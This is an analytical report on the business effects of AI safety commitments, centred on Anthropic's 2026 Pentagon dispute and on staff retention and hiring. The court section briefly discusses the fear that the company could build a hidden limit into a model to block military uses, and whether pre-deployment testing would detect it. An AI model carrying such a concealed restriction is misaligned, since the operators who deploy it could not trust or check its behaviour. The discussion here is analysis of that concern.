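Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

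Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. Google and Elon Musk's xAI also moved to take on classified work.

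The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. Under the law it cited, a supply-chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, according to the think tank AEI. In a four-page memo, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company was using the negotiations for publicity and becoming hostile in the press.

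### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California judge blocked the government's measures in March. On August 27 she ruled that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. The judge also found the designation hard to reconcile with an email Michael sent Amodei a day after Hegseth signed the designation, which said, "I think we are very close here."

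In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

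The judges disagreed partly about which danger mattered. Anthropic showed in the California case that it cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. That does not rule out Anthropic building a hidden limit into the next model before delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new model before using it, and the California judge found nothing in the government's records to explain why those tests would miss such a limit.

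Opinion outside the courts was also split. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the August decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. AEI considered the Pentagon's concerns fundamentally legitimate but found serious failures in how it acted on them.

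The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open that month.

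### Why the refusal is better evidence than a policy

Any company can publish a policy against autonomous weapons, and it loses nothing by doing so until a customer asks for one. Anthropic kept its limits after the Pentagon had told it what it would lose by refusing. That made the refusal a costly signal, because a company that did not care about the limits would have been better off signing. OpenAI's quick agreement is weaker evidence that it was careless, because it said its deal included safeguards. Amodei dismissed these as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer, which is a reason to discount his view.

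The refusal is still an imperfect signal of how careful Anthropic is. Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions. Giving in could also have damaged trust in a company that sells itself on safety, as Fortune (2026) noted before the deadline. And the limits concerned what one customer could do with Claude, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would delay a dangerous model or spend more on testing it.

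It is also unclear how much of what Anthropic lost was due to the limits themselves. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and a large contract. The California judge concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. If she was right, a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. But the government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had kept silent. In their April order, the appeals judges described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

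### The customers who left

Federal agencies reacted fastest, and by early March at least a dozen had begun cutting off Claude, including the Treasury, the State Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The March injunction blocked the order they were following but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $14 billion in February. The greater danger came from Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested billions in Anthropic and also supplied the military. If they had obeyed the ban as he announced it, Anthropic could have lost computing suppliers as well as customers.

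In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) tried to calm customers by pointing out that the formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post and covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Some customers were not reassured. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which has nothing to do with defence.

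Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. It expected its total 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was asking the judge for protection, and the injunction kept the full set of measures from taking effect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites a larger estimate from unnamed insiders, of tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. None of these figures measures sales that Anthropic has lost.

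Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, Nolan reported. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Such lost sales are hard to count, because a cautious company can simply leave Anthropic off its short list.

Parts of the government still worked with Anthropic. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Claude Mythos and soon gave government partners access. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Insiders had told Axios that Claude was far better for warfare than any competing model. Anthropic was able to refuse partly because its product was hard to replace, and a company with a weaker model might have lost more by refusing.

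### The customers who arrived

The journalist Booth reported that Claude passed ChatGPT on February 28, the day after Trump's order, to become the top free app in Apple's US store. According to Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Claude also led the Android store, and Anthropic said that more people signed up on March 2 than on any previous day. These are real gains in attention, but a free download brings in no money by itself. The ranking also doesn't show how many people cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions over OpenAI's own Pentagon deal, because a person can install Claude and keep paying for ChatGPT.

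Anthropic's later accounts give a sense of what new users might be worth. In the year to September 2026, customers spending at least $100,000 provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, or roughly $230 each.

| Loss to replace | New customers needed at $230 a year |
|---|---|
| Pentagon contract, at most $100 million a year | about 430,000 |
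| $2 billion, a low reading of "multiple billions" | about 8.7 million |

Several hundred thousand extra customers is plausible for an app that topped both stores, but nearly nine million would be more than a fifth of all Anthropic's smaller customers. The surge could therefore have made up for the lost contract, but probably not for the losses Anthropic feared. This comparison tends to overstate revenue from the new users, because the average includes small businesses and many people who download a free app never pay.

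Anthropic's revenue grew quickly throughout the dispute, but the dispute did not cause most of that growth. Its run-rate passed $19 billion in the first week of March, up from about $14 billion a few weeks earlier. New customers paying $230 a year each could have added that $5 billion only if more than 20 million of them had begun paying within days. People familiar with the matter credited much of the increase to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Posts $19B in Revenue as Talks With the Pentagon Resume*. Revenue had also been rising steeply before the dispute became public, from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

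### What investors wanted

Mathews spoke to six Anthropic investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its views on surveillance and weapons but disliked the public argument over national security, and thought America's adversaries would accept fewer constraints. He expected little financial damage because it was "really just one contract".

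Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected a net benefit, with "contracts lost but millions of supporters won". He added that Amodei had done the right thing even if it hurt the company. An investor would need that attitude to pay extra for safety, but Hable was one of about 270 shareholders. Another of the six told Mathews they had believed language models would never succeed unless people could trust them, which is a commercial reason to back a careful company.

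The largest investors had more to lose. Amazon had an obvious conflict of interest because it supplies the military. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. He also met Amodei. Two venture firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a solution. These investors seem to have cared more about ending the dispute than about Anthropic winning it, though none of this proves that they asked Amodei to drop the limits.

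Investors of a different kind supported Anthropic in court. The Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Investor Advocates for Social Justice were among those who signed one brief. They resemble the foundations that Barber and colleagues found willing to accept lower returns for a social aim, though filing a brief costs much less than buying shares at a higher price.

The dispute did not stop Anthropic from raising money. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, but its revenue grew even faster, so the rise is not evidence that investors rewarded the refusal.

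### Support from rivals' staff

On March 9, nearly 40 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's AI leader Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in court, according to the news briefings in The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. They argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand how AI could cause a catastrophe. Four days later, employees of the two companies filed a second brief in Washington, in their personal capacities.

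This is unusual support for a competitor, especially as both employers were taking over the work that Anthropic had lost. BGR also reported consternation inside OpenAI about its deal. An AI company that hires from a small pool of researchers can benefit from their respect. But the signatories were a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and Anthropic would gain as an employer only if some of them joined it or if its own researchers turned down offers they would otherwise have accepted. The size of any such effect and its value in pay are unknown.

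Amodei evidently saw the dispute as a chance to strengthen staff loyalty. In his memo to them, he wrote that the public saw Anthropic "as the heroes", and that the Pentagon disfavoured the company for supporting regulation and keeping its red lines. The memo soon leaked, and government lawyers cited it in court as further evidence against the company.

### A rough account

In this table, "measured" means that a contract, court record or public ranking supports the entry, even if nobody has published its dollar value.

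| Item | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Losses** | | |
| Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million over two years | Measured as a maximum |
| Agencies that began cutting off Claude | At least a dozen | Measured; revenue unknown |
| Partner that switched models for FDA work | Part or all of a multi-million-dollar contract | Measured; exact loss unknown |
| 2026 revenue if every measure had stood | "Multiple billions" | Estimated by Anthropic |
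| Government-related contracts in coming years | Tens of billions | Estimated by unnamed insiders |
| Other businesses that delayed or avoided buying | No figure | Unknown |
| **Gains** | | |
| App downloads | First place in both main stores | Measured; revenue unknown |
| New accounts | Record day on March 2 | Reported by Anthropic; number unknown |
| Subscribers who left ChatGPT for Claude | No figure | Unknown |
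| Researchers hired or kept | No figure | Unknown |
| Effect on Anthropic's valuation | No figure | Unknown |

The entries cannot be added up, because Anthropic's estimate of its 2026 losses already includes much of the government and contractor business listed separately. The estimate also reflects a ban that the California court stopped. The lasting loss depends heavily on the Washington case, because the designation upheld there still keeps Claude out of defence work.

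### What were people rewarding?

The new users may have admired Anthropic's caution, disliked Trump's attacks on the company, or heard of Claude for the first time. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", which gave his opponents a reason to download the app regardless of their views on AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who called the dispute "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". Mathews also noted that Anthropic had many European investors, who tend to be less sympathetic to the Pentagon.

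The timing of Claude's rise in the app store doesn't show whether people were responding to the publicity or to Anthropic's stance on safety. Claude reached first place a day after the president denounced the company, although the two limits had been in Anthropic's military terms since 2024 without prompting a surge. Publicity would explain that timing, but so would concern for safety, because the limits became convincing only once Anthropic had accepted losses to keep them.

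Anthropic's supporters in court had varied reasons too. They included the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior military officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations. Many would probably have objected to the government punishing any company for its speech, even one with no safety policy. The limit on mass surveillance also appeals to people who care about their own privacy, which is a different concern from preventing an AI catastrophe.

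Later evidence suggests that the attention faded. In Zou's June survey, about three months after the surge, few people used Claude as their main assistant, and non-users trusted it less than ChatGPT or Gemini. Without a similar survey from before February, we can't rule out that Claude's small share was an improvement. But if the refusal had persuaded the general public that Anthropic was unusually trustworthy, non-users should have trusted Claude more than they did.

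## Does a safety mission help a company hire and keep skilled staff?

Anthropic has hired many more engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind than it has lost to them, and few of its research staff leave. Its safety mission probably helps it attract and keep staff, especially those who already worry about AI. But the rise in Anthropic's share price gave even people indifferent to safety a strong reason to join and stay, and no study has separated the two effects. When current and former DeepMind staff explained a wave of departures in 2026, they cited money, morale and the AI race, not safety.

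### How long staff stay

SignalFire (2025), a venture firm that invests in AI start-ups, compared the share of employees the leading labs had kept for two years. Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%, while Meta as a whole had kept 64%.

Yearly departures are easier to picture. If the same fraction of staff leaves each year, the fraction that stays each year is the square root of the two-year rate:

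yearly departures per 1,000 staff = 1,000 × (1 − √two-year retention rate)

If Anthropic keeps 80% of new employees for two years, and the same share of those remaining leaves each year, its annual retention rate is about 89.4%. Of 1,000 new employees, 106 would leave in the first year and 94 in the second, leaving 800.

| Company | Two-year retention | Yearly departures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
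| Anthropic | 80% | 106 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 117 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 181 |
| Meta | 64% | 200 |

SignalFire compiled the rates from public LinkedIn profiles, using its own software, which tracks more than 650 million people. Employees write these profiles, and some enter the wrong dates or never update them. The firm left out xAI because it was too new, and could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of Meta. SignalFire also uses the software to help the start-ups it funds hire staff, so the report also advertises its data. This gives the firm a reason to publish striking findings, but not to favour Anthropic.

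Anthropic's retention rate is based on a small group of people. They joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and the company still had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023. In a group of 200, chance alone could move an 80% rate by five or six points in either direction, so the two-point lead over DeepMind means very little. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is probably real, but the period includes OpenAI's staff revolt of November 2023, which had more than one cause.

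Contracts may also keep some people in their jobs. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's rivals were using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements to try to keep elite researchers. These agreements stop people who leave from joining a competitor for a time. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, does not enforce them. DeepMind's headquarters are in London, where they can be enforceable, so its 78% retention rate may overstate how many of its staff wanted to stay.

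SignalFire (2026) gave no new retention rates for the AI labs, but it reported that about 90 of every 1,000 engineers at 12 large technology companies left in a year, slightly fewer than Anthropic's 106. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because new employees are usually the most likely to leave and established companies have many long-serving staff. Even so, Anthropic's early retention looks good for a young company, but not extraordinary.

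### Who moves where

SignalFire's 2025 report found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire thought some of this was to be expected, because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

Differences in size and growth could produce a lopsided ratio even if engineers had no preference between two labs. Suppose one lab has 3,000 engineers and hires 500 people a year, while another has 1,000 engineers and hires 1,000. Without any preference, the number of moves in each direction would be proportional to the number of engineers at the lab they leave multiplied by the number of people hired by the lab they join. That gives 3,000 × 1,000 against 1,000 × 500, or six moves to the smaller lab for every move away from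 it. An 8-to-1 ratio is therefore much weaker evidence of preference than it sounds.

The best figures for 2026 come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's finding that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to roughly 2 in summer 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the latest 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

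Fast growth also raises this ratio, but here we can estimate by how much. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. At that rate, OpenAI would gain a net 970 people for every 1,000 it had at the start of a year. If it hires 5.7 people for each one who leaves, it must lose about 206 and hire about 1,176. The same calculation for Anthropic gives only 72 departures.

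If Anthropic had grown at its actual rate but lost people at OpenAI's rate, its ratio would have been about 8. Faster growth therefore explains only a small part of the gap between OpenAI's 5.7 and Anthropic's 22, and the rest comes from people leaving Anthropic at a lower rate. The estimate is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios cover only 2025.

A 2025 analysis by SignalFire, described in Tech Today's *SignalFire*, gave Anthropic a much smaller lead than Zeki did, though it ranked the companies in the same order. Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. At the growth rate Zeki measured, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that Anthropic lost about 900 people a year for every 1,000 it started with, which is incompatible with 80% retention over two years. The two firms must be counting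 different jobs or different kinds of departure. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) added that the young labs' small size and short history made their retention difficult to assess.

### A company full of new people

Many of Anthropic's employees joined too recently to have had much time to leave. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that half of the staff had been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Kedrosky is an outsider, but his estimate fits the other data. A workforce growing by 152% a year doubles in nine months, so if few people leave, half of the staff will have arrived within that time.

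New employees at start-ups also have a financial reason to delay leaving. Companies commonly release a grant of shares over four years, a process called vesting, and often release nothing in the first year. Anyone who resigns after eight months under such a scheme leaves with no shares. A company that doubles its staff every nine months will therefore have few departures for a while, even if many employees plan to leave.

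The two-year retention rate avoids this problem because it compares people at the same stage of employment, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on that measure can't be explained by its staff having joined more recently. But the Anthropic employees it covers joined a small research company with little or no revenue, which probably attracted people with a stronger interest in safety than a typical recruit in 2026. Their behaviour is better evidence about the early Anthropic than about the company that went public.

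### What a share grant was worth

The growth in Anthropic's value made it expensive for staff to leave. The table shows how the value of a share grant worth $1 million at the March 2025 valuation changed. The figures are not adjusted for dilution, which is the drop in each share's portion of the company when the company issues new shares.

| Funding round | Valuation | Value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
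| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $1 million |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $3.0 million |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $6.2 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $15.7 million |

The final figure is about $12.5 million after allowing for the new shares sold to investors in the last three rounds. An employee who received the grant in March 2025 and resigned a year later would typically have given up three-quarters of it.

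A $1 million grant at OpenAI in March 2025 would have grown to about $2.8 million a year later, before dilution, which is a much smaller gain than at Anthropic. Someone choosing between the two companies purely for money would therefore have done better at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. Because the financial incentive and the safety mission both favored Anthropic, we can't tell from the flow of staff which one attracted them.

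*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reported that the average stake of Anthropic's 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million at the IPO offer price, and that an estimated 598 employees besides the founders had more than $100 million each. But Kedrosky pointed out that recent hires had received their shares at much higher prices, so they had benefited far less from the company's past growth.

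Anthropic also doesn't save money by paying people badly. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put its wage costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or at least $1.2 million a year. This doesn't prove that the mission has no effect on pay, since Anthropic might have had to spend even more without it. But a company that relied on its mission to hire people for less would not normally have such high wage costs.

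Anthropic's IPO may eventually provide a better test of whether the mission keeps staff. On the first day of trading, Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Companies usually bar employees from selling shares for some months after an IPO. Once they can sell, those whose shares have fully vested will lose most of their financial reason to stay, so the number who resign will be informative. The test will still be imperfect, because people with $40 million may retire from a job they believe in.

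### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to assemble a leading research team in a few weeks. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often personally made very large offers to researchers, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. This is closer to an experiment than most evidence on staff movements, because one employer suddenly offered much more money to people at several labs at about the same time.

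Dario Amodei refused to match the offers, saying it would be unfair to pay more to people Meta had happened to target than to equally talented colleagues. He also said that his employees were staying anyway. Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, said on *Lenny's Podcast* that July that they stayed because at best they would make money at Meta, while at Anthropic they could affect the future of humanity. Both men had an obvious interest in discouraging further departures, and neither said how many people had received an offer.

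The first recruits fit their account. In a memo to Meta's staff on June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg named 11 people who had joined or were about to join his new AI group. Seven had come from OpenAI and one, Joel Pobar, from Anthropic. Pobar had previously worked at Meta for 11 years.

These numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. OpenAI was a much larger company, so it would have lost more people even if staff at both labs were equally loyal. Meta may also have made more offers to OpenAI staff, perhaps because it wanted their expertise in particular kinds of model. Without the number of offers, we can't calculate what share of them each company's staff turned down.

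Anthropic's employees also had financial reasons to refuse Meta's offers. Suppose Meta offered an engineer $20 million, and accepting meant forfeiting unvested Anthropic shares worth $5 million at the March 2025 valuation. Measured at that valuation, she would give up $15 million for the mission by refusing. If she correctly expected the September valuation, which made her shares worth nearly $15 million, she would give up only about $5 million. At the February 2026 valuation, her shares were worth about $31 million, or $11 million more than Meta's offer.

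She could not have known this in July 2025, and the shares were riskier than a guaranteed payment. But Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose fivefold between January and August that year, and its staff were well placed to notice. An engineer who expected that growth to continue had a financial reason to stay, whether or not she cared about safety. Even an engineer who did care might not have turned down $20 million without the prospect of a higher share price.

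Meta's money did attract many others. Meta was the second most common destination for people leaving DeepMind in the year to August 2026. DeepMind employees had complained about their position in the AI race and sinking morale, among other things, which may explain why money swayed them more than it swayed staff at a company whose revenue was rising fast.

### Freedom, colleagues and success

SignalFire attributed Anthropic's lead to researchers' autonomy, flexible working, a culture of open argument, and careers that don't force good engineers into management. It also thought that programmers liked Claude and wanted to work on a product they used. It did not credit safety. SignalFire does not say how much weight it gave each explanation, and some of them overlap with the mission, since a company with a clear purpose may find it easier to trust researchers to choose their own work.

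Recent departures from DeepMind show how much research freedom matters to staff. Three current and two former employees told Nolan that people had left for several reasons, including cash offers from rivals and shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Others told her that the lab had moved from open-ended science towards improving and selling Gemini. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," one former engineer said. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. Zeki's researchers thought this might have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

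Well-known researchers can bring others with them. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. Within a day of Jumper's departure, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, went to OpenAI. If Jumper chose Anthropic for its mission, the mission may have indirectly helped the company hire Adler and Pritzel too, but nobody has published evidence of why he chose Anthropic.

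Another departure shows that someone can admire a company without choosing to work there. Jeff Dean, who had supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon in March, left Google in August after 27 years. He started a company called Discovery Loop with several colleagues rather than joining Anthropic.

Companies without a reputation for caution can also keep staff well. In August 2026 the head of the recruitment firm Christian & Timbers ranked American technology companies by how hard their staff were to poach, according to the Thai news site RYT9. Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, the defence software company Palantir, and DeepMind. The ranking is one recruiter's judgement, based on six months of research that included interviews with executives. If it is roughly right, a strong sense of purpose may help a company keep staff even when that purpose has little to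 do with AI safety. Palantir's supporters are often as committed to its military work as Anthropic's are to safety. However, rapid growth in the share price would produce the same ranking.

### What staff say about their motives

Amodei says that safety has brought Anthropic many recruits. In his November 2026 essay, he wrote that the company had recruited thousands of candidates and that many had joined because of "some responsible or positive practice", Fore reported. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He said that rivals then often look more closely at Anthropic's policies, and may set up a similar team after hearing the same reason several times.

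Amodei's account is plausible, but it is the company's own, and new employees have a reason to tell the chief executive what he wants to hear. It also implies that the hiring advantage is temporary, because if rivals copy a safety practice to attract researchers, everyone becomes somewhat safer and Anthropic loses its edge. Amodei presents this as a benefit, since he wants to stop companies competing by neglecting safety, but it may disappoint shareholders who hope for a lasting premium.

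By the summer of 2026, Amodei seemed less sure about his recruits. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, wrote that he was reportedly concerned that new employees were not there for the mission, a much milder claim than the headline. Later the same month, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic's job candidates were being asked a blunt question about money. This is stronger evidence than Amodei's claims about responsible practices, because it is awkward for a company that sells itself on its mission. It suggests that by then the prospect of getting rich was enough to attract many people.

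An interview question is unlikely to keep out applicants who mainly want the shares, because anyone clever enough to work at a leading AI lab can guess that they shouldn't say so. An applicant's commitment to safety would be more convincing if they accepted a smaller grant of shares than a rival had offered, or had worked on AI safety before it paid well.

Anthropic issues its staff Class E shares, which carry votes but no claim on profits, so the shares would not interest people who wanted only money. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. New recruits' motives therefore matter to investors who care about safety as well as to managers. Employees who joined for the mission might defend the Trust against pressure for higher profits, while those with most of their wealth in Anthropic's shares might side against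 it.

Independent surveys show that AI researchers care about safety, but they don't show how much researchers would give up for it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. About two-thirds wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Respondents had moderate trust in most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, but low trust in Facebook. The survey predates Anthropic and ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed since.

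Despite low trust in the company, Facebook's owner, Meta, hired three research and engineering staff for every one who left in 2025. Some researchers surely refused to work there because of its reputation, but enough others were willing. A more useful survey would estimate how much pay researchers would give up for safety. It would have them choose between realistic job offers that differed in pay, computing power, colleagues and safety policy, as Zou did with subscription plans for AI assistants.

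### Experiments in other industries

Experiments with other kinds of workers have come closer to measuring how much pay people would give up for an employer's mission. In Burbano's experiments, a message about the employer's social responsibility lowered the pay that some workers asked for. On one of the two job sites, the message mainly affected the best performers.

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real company and hired people to do data work. They randomly varied the pay they advertised and whether they told job-seekers about the company's socially useful work. Mentioning this work increased the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as raising the wage by 36%. The people it attracted were also more productive and did higher-quality work. The social message and higher pay reinforced each other, so a company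 would gain most from using both. Anthropic already combines its mission with share grants worth millions of dollars.

*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) reports the Brazilian experiment that Rauter described. The preference for responsible employers was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. The researchers combined this result with employment records in a model of the whole labour market, and found that responsible practices would widen the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

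| Experiment | Workers | Effect of the employer's social message |
|---|---|---|
| Burbano | Freelancers on two online job sites | Bids 44% lower on one site; little average effect on the other |
| Hedblom and co-authors | Applicants for data work in the United States | 25% more applicants, equal to a 36% pay rise |
| Colonnelli and co-authors | Job-seekers in Brazil | Worth about 10% of the average wage |

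None of these people had a $20 million offer. Someone bidding for a short online job may know almost nothing about the employer, so a single message about its good works can change her opinion a lot. An AI researcher has probably met the people she would work with, used the company's models, and read its critics. She will also know that its rivals publish safety policies.

Very high pay could make the mission matter more or less. A person who already has $40 million gains little from another million, so she can afford to choose work she believes in. But the differences between offers are also far larger than in ordinary job markets, and someone willing to give up at most 10% of her pay for the mission will still leave if a competitor offers to double it.

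If the Brazilian figure of 10% held at Anthropic, where each employee costs $1.2 million a year, the mission would save $120,000 per employee annually, or about $640 million across 5,300 employees. If that saving grew by 5% a year and investors discounted it at 10%, it would be worth roughly $13 billion by Damodaran's formula, less than 1% of Anthropic's value at the IPO. The mission could be worth much more if it attracts even a few people whose ideas substantially improve Claude. Burbano's and Hedblom's experiments both suggest that responsible employers attract better workers, but neither involved jobs where one person could make that much difference.

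### Which workers a safety mission attracts

The average effect of a safety mission on hiring matters less than how many researchers would take lower pay to work on safety. Suppose 1,000 researchers are good enough to work at a leading lab. Two hundred of them would accept $200,000 a year less than the market rate to work on safety, and the other 800 would accept no pay cut. A company that needs 150 people can hire them all from the first group and save $30 million a year. A company that needs 500 must hire at least 300 from the second group at the full market rate.

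If the company then pays everyone at the same level equally, as Amodei argued that Anthropic should, it no longer saves money on pay. It still benefits, because a rival that wants to poach one of the 200 has to offer more than $200,000 above her current pay. The mission would then mainly reduce turnover among a committed minority. That is consistent with Anthropic's very high pay and the difficulty of poaching its staff, but rising share prices could explain this equally well.

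The committed minority probably shrinks as a share of the workforce as a company grows. SignalFire found in 2026 that the leading AI labs were coming to resemble large technology companies, with similar proportions of staff in sales, marketing and design. Human resources and recruitment accounted for 9.2% of employees across six labs, a larger share than at the big technology companies. At that rate, Anthropic would have nearly 500 people in these roles. Salespeople can care about AI safety as much as researchers do, but they have many employers to choose from and have had little reason to think about the subject before applying.

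Anthropic tries to pass its beliefs on to the people it hires. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article, reports that Amodei leads the company partly through essays, long internal memos and talks to all staff twice a month. This could turn some people who came for the money into believers, but it could also put off capable researchers who think the dangers are exaggerated or who dislike being told what to believe. Turnover figures cover only people who joined, so they leave out anyone who was put off from applying.

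A safety mission can also fail to attract or keep the people most frightened of advanced AI. Some may refuse to help any company build it, much as the most worried investors may refuse to fund one. Others join, hoping to make the technology safer, and later change their minds. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. The people a safety-focused company recruits most easily may also be the quickest to leave if they decide it isn't keeping its promises.

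## What happens when people stop believing a company's safety promises?

AI companies have lost researchers and allies over doubts about their safety promises, but nobody has traced a fall in sales or valuation to those doubts. OpenAI lost both leaders of its main long-term safety team in May 2024, and five months later it raised money at nearly twice its earlier valuation. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unsafe development, and by May investors valued it at two and a half times as much. The first measurable costs may come from the courts, where California and Florida accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety.

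### How a good reputation becomes a liability

If staff who accept lower pay for a company's safety mission stop believing in it, the company has to make up the difference or risk losing them. Making up the difference for the 200 committed researchers in the earlier example would cost up to $40 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford that, since it already spends about $6.4 billion a year on its 5,300 employees. The damage would be far greater if the people who left were hard to replace or took colleagues with them.

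Customers have less reason to react. A bank can test for itself whether a model gives reliable answers, and a broken promise about preventing catastrophes doesn't change the results. But the bank can't easily check what an AI company does with its data, so it may worry that a company that broke one promise will break others.

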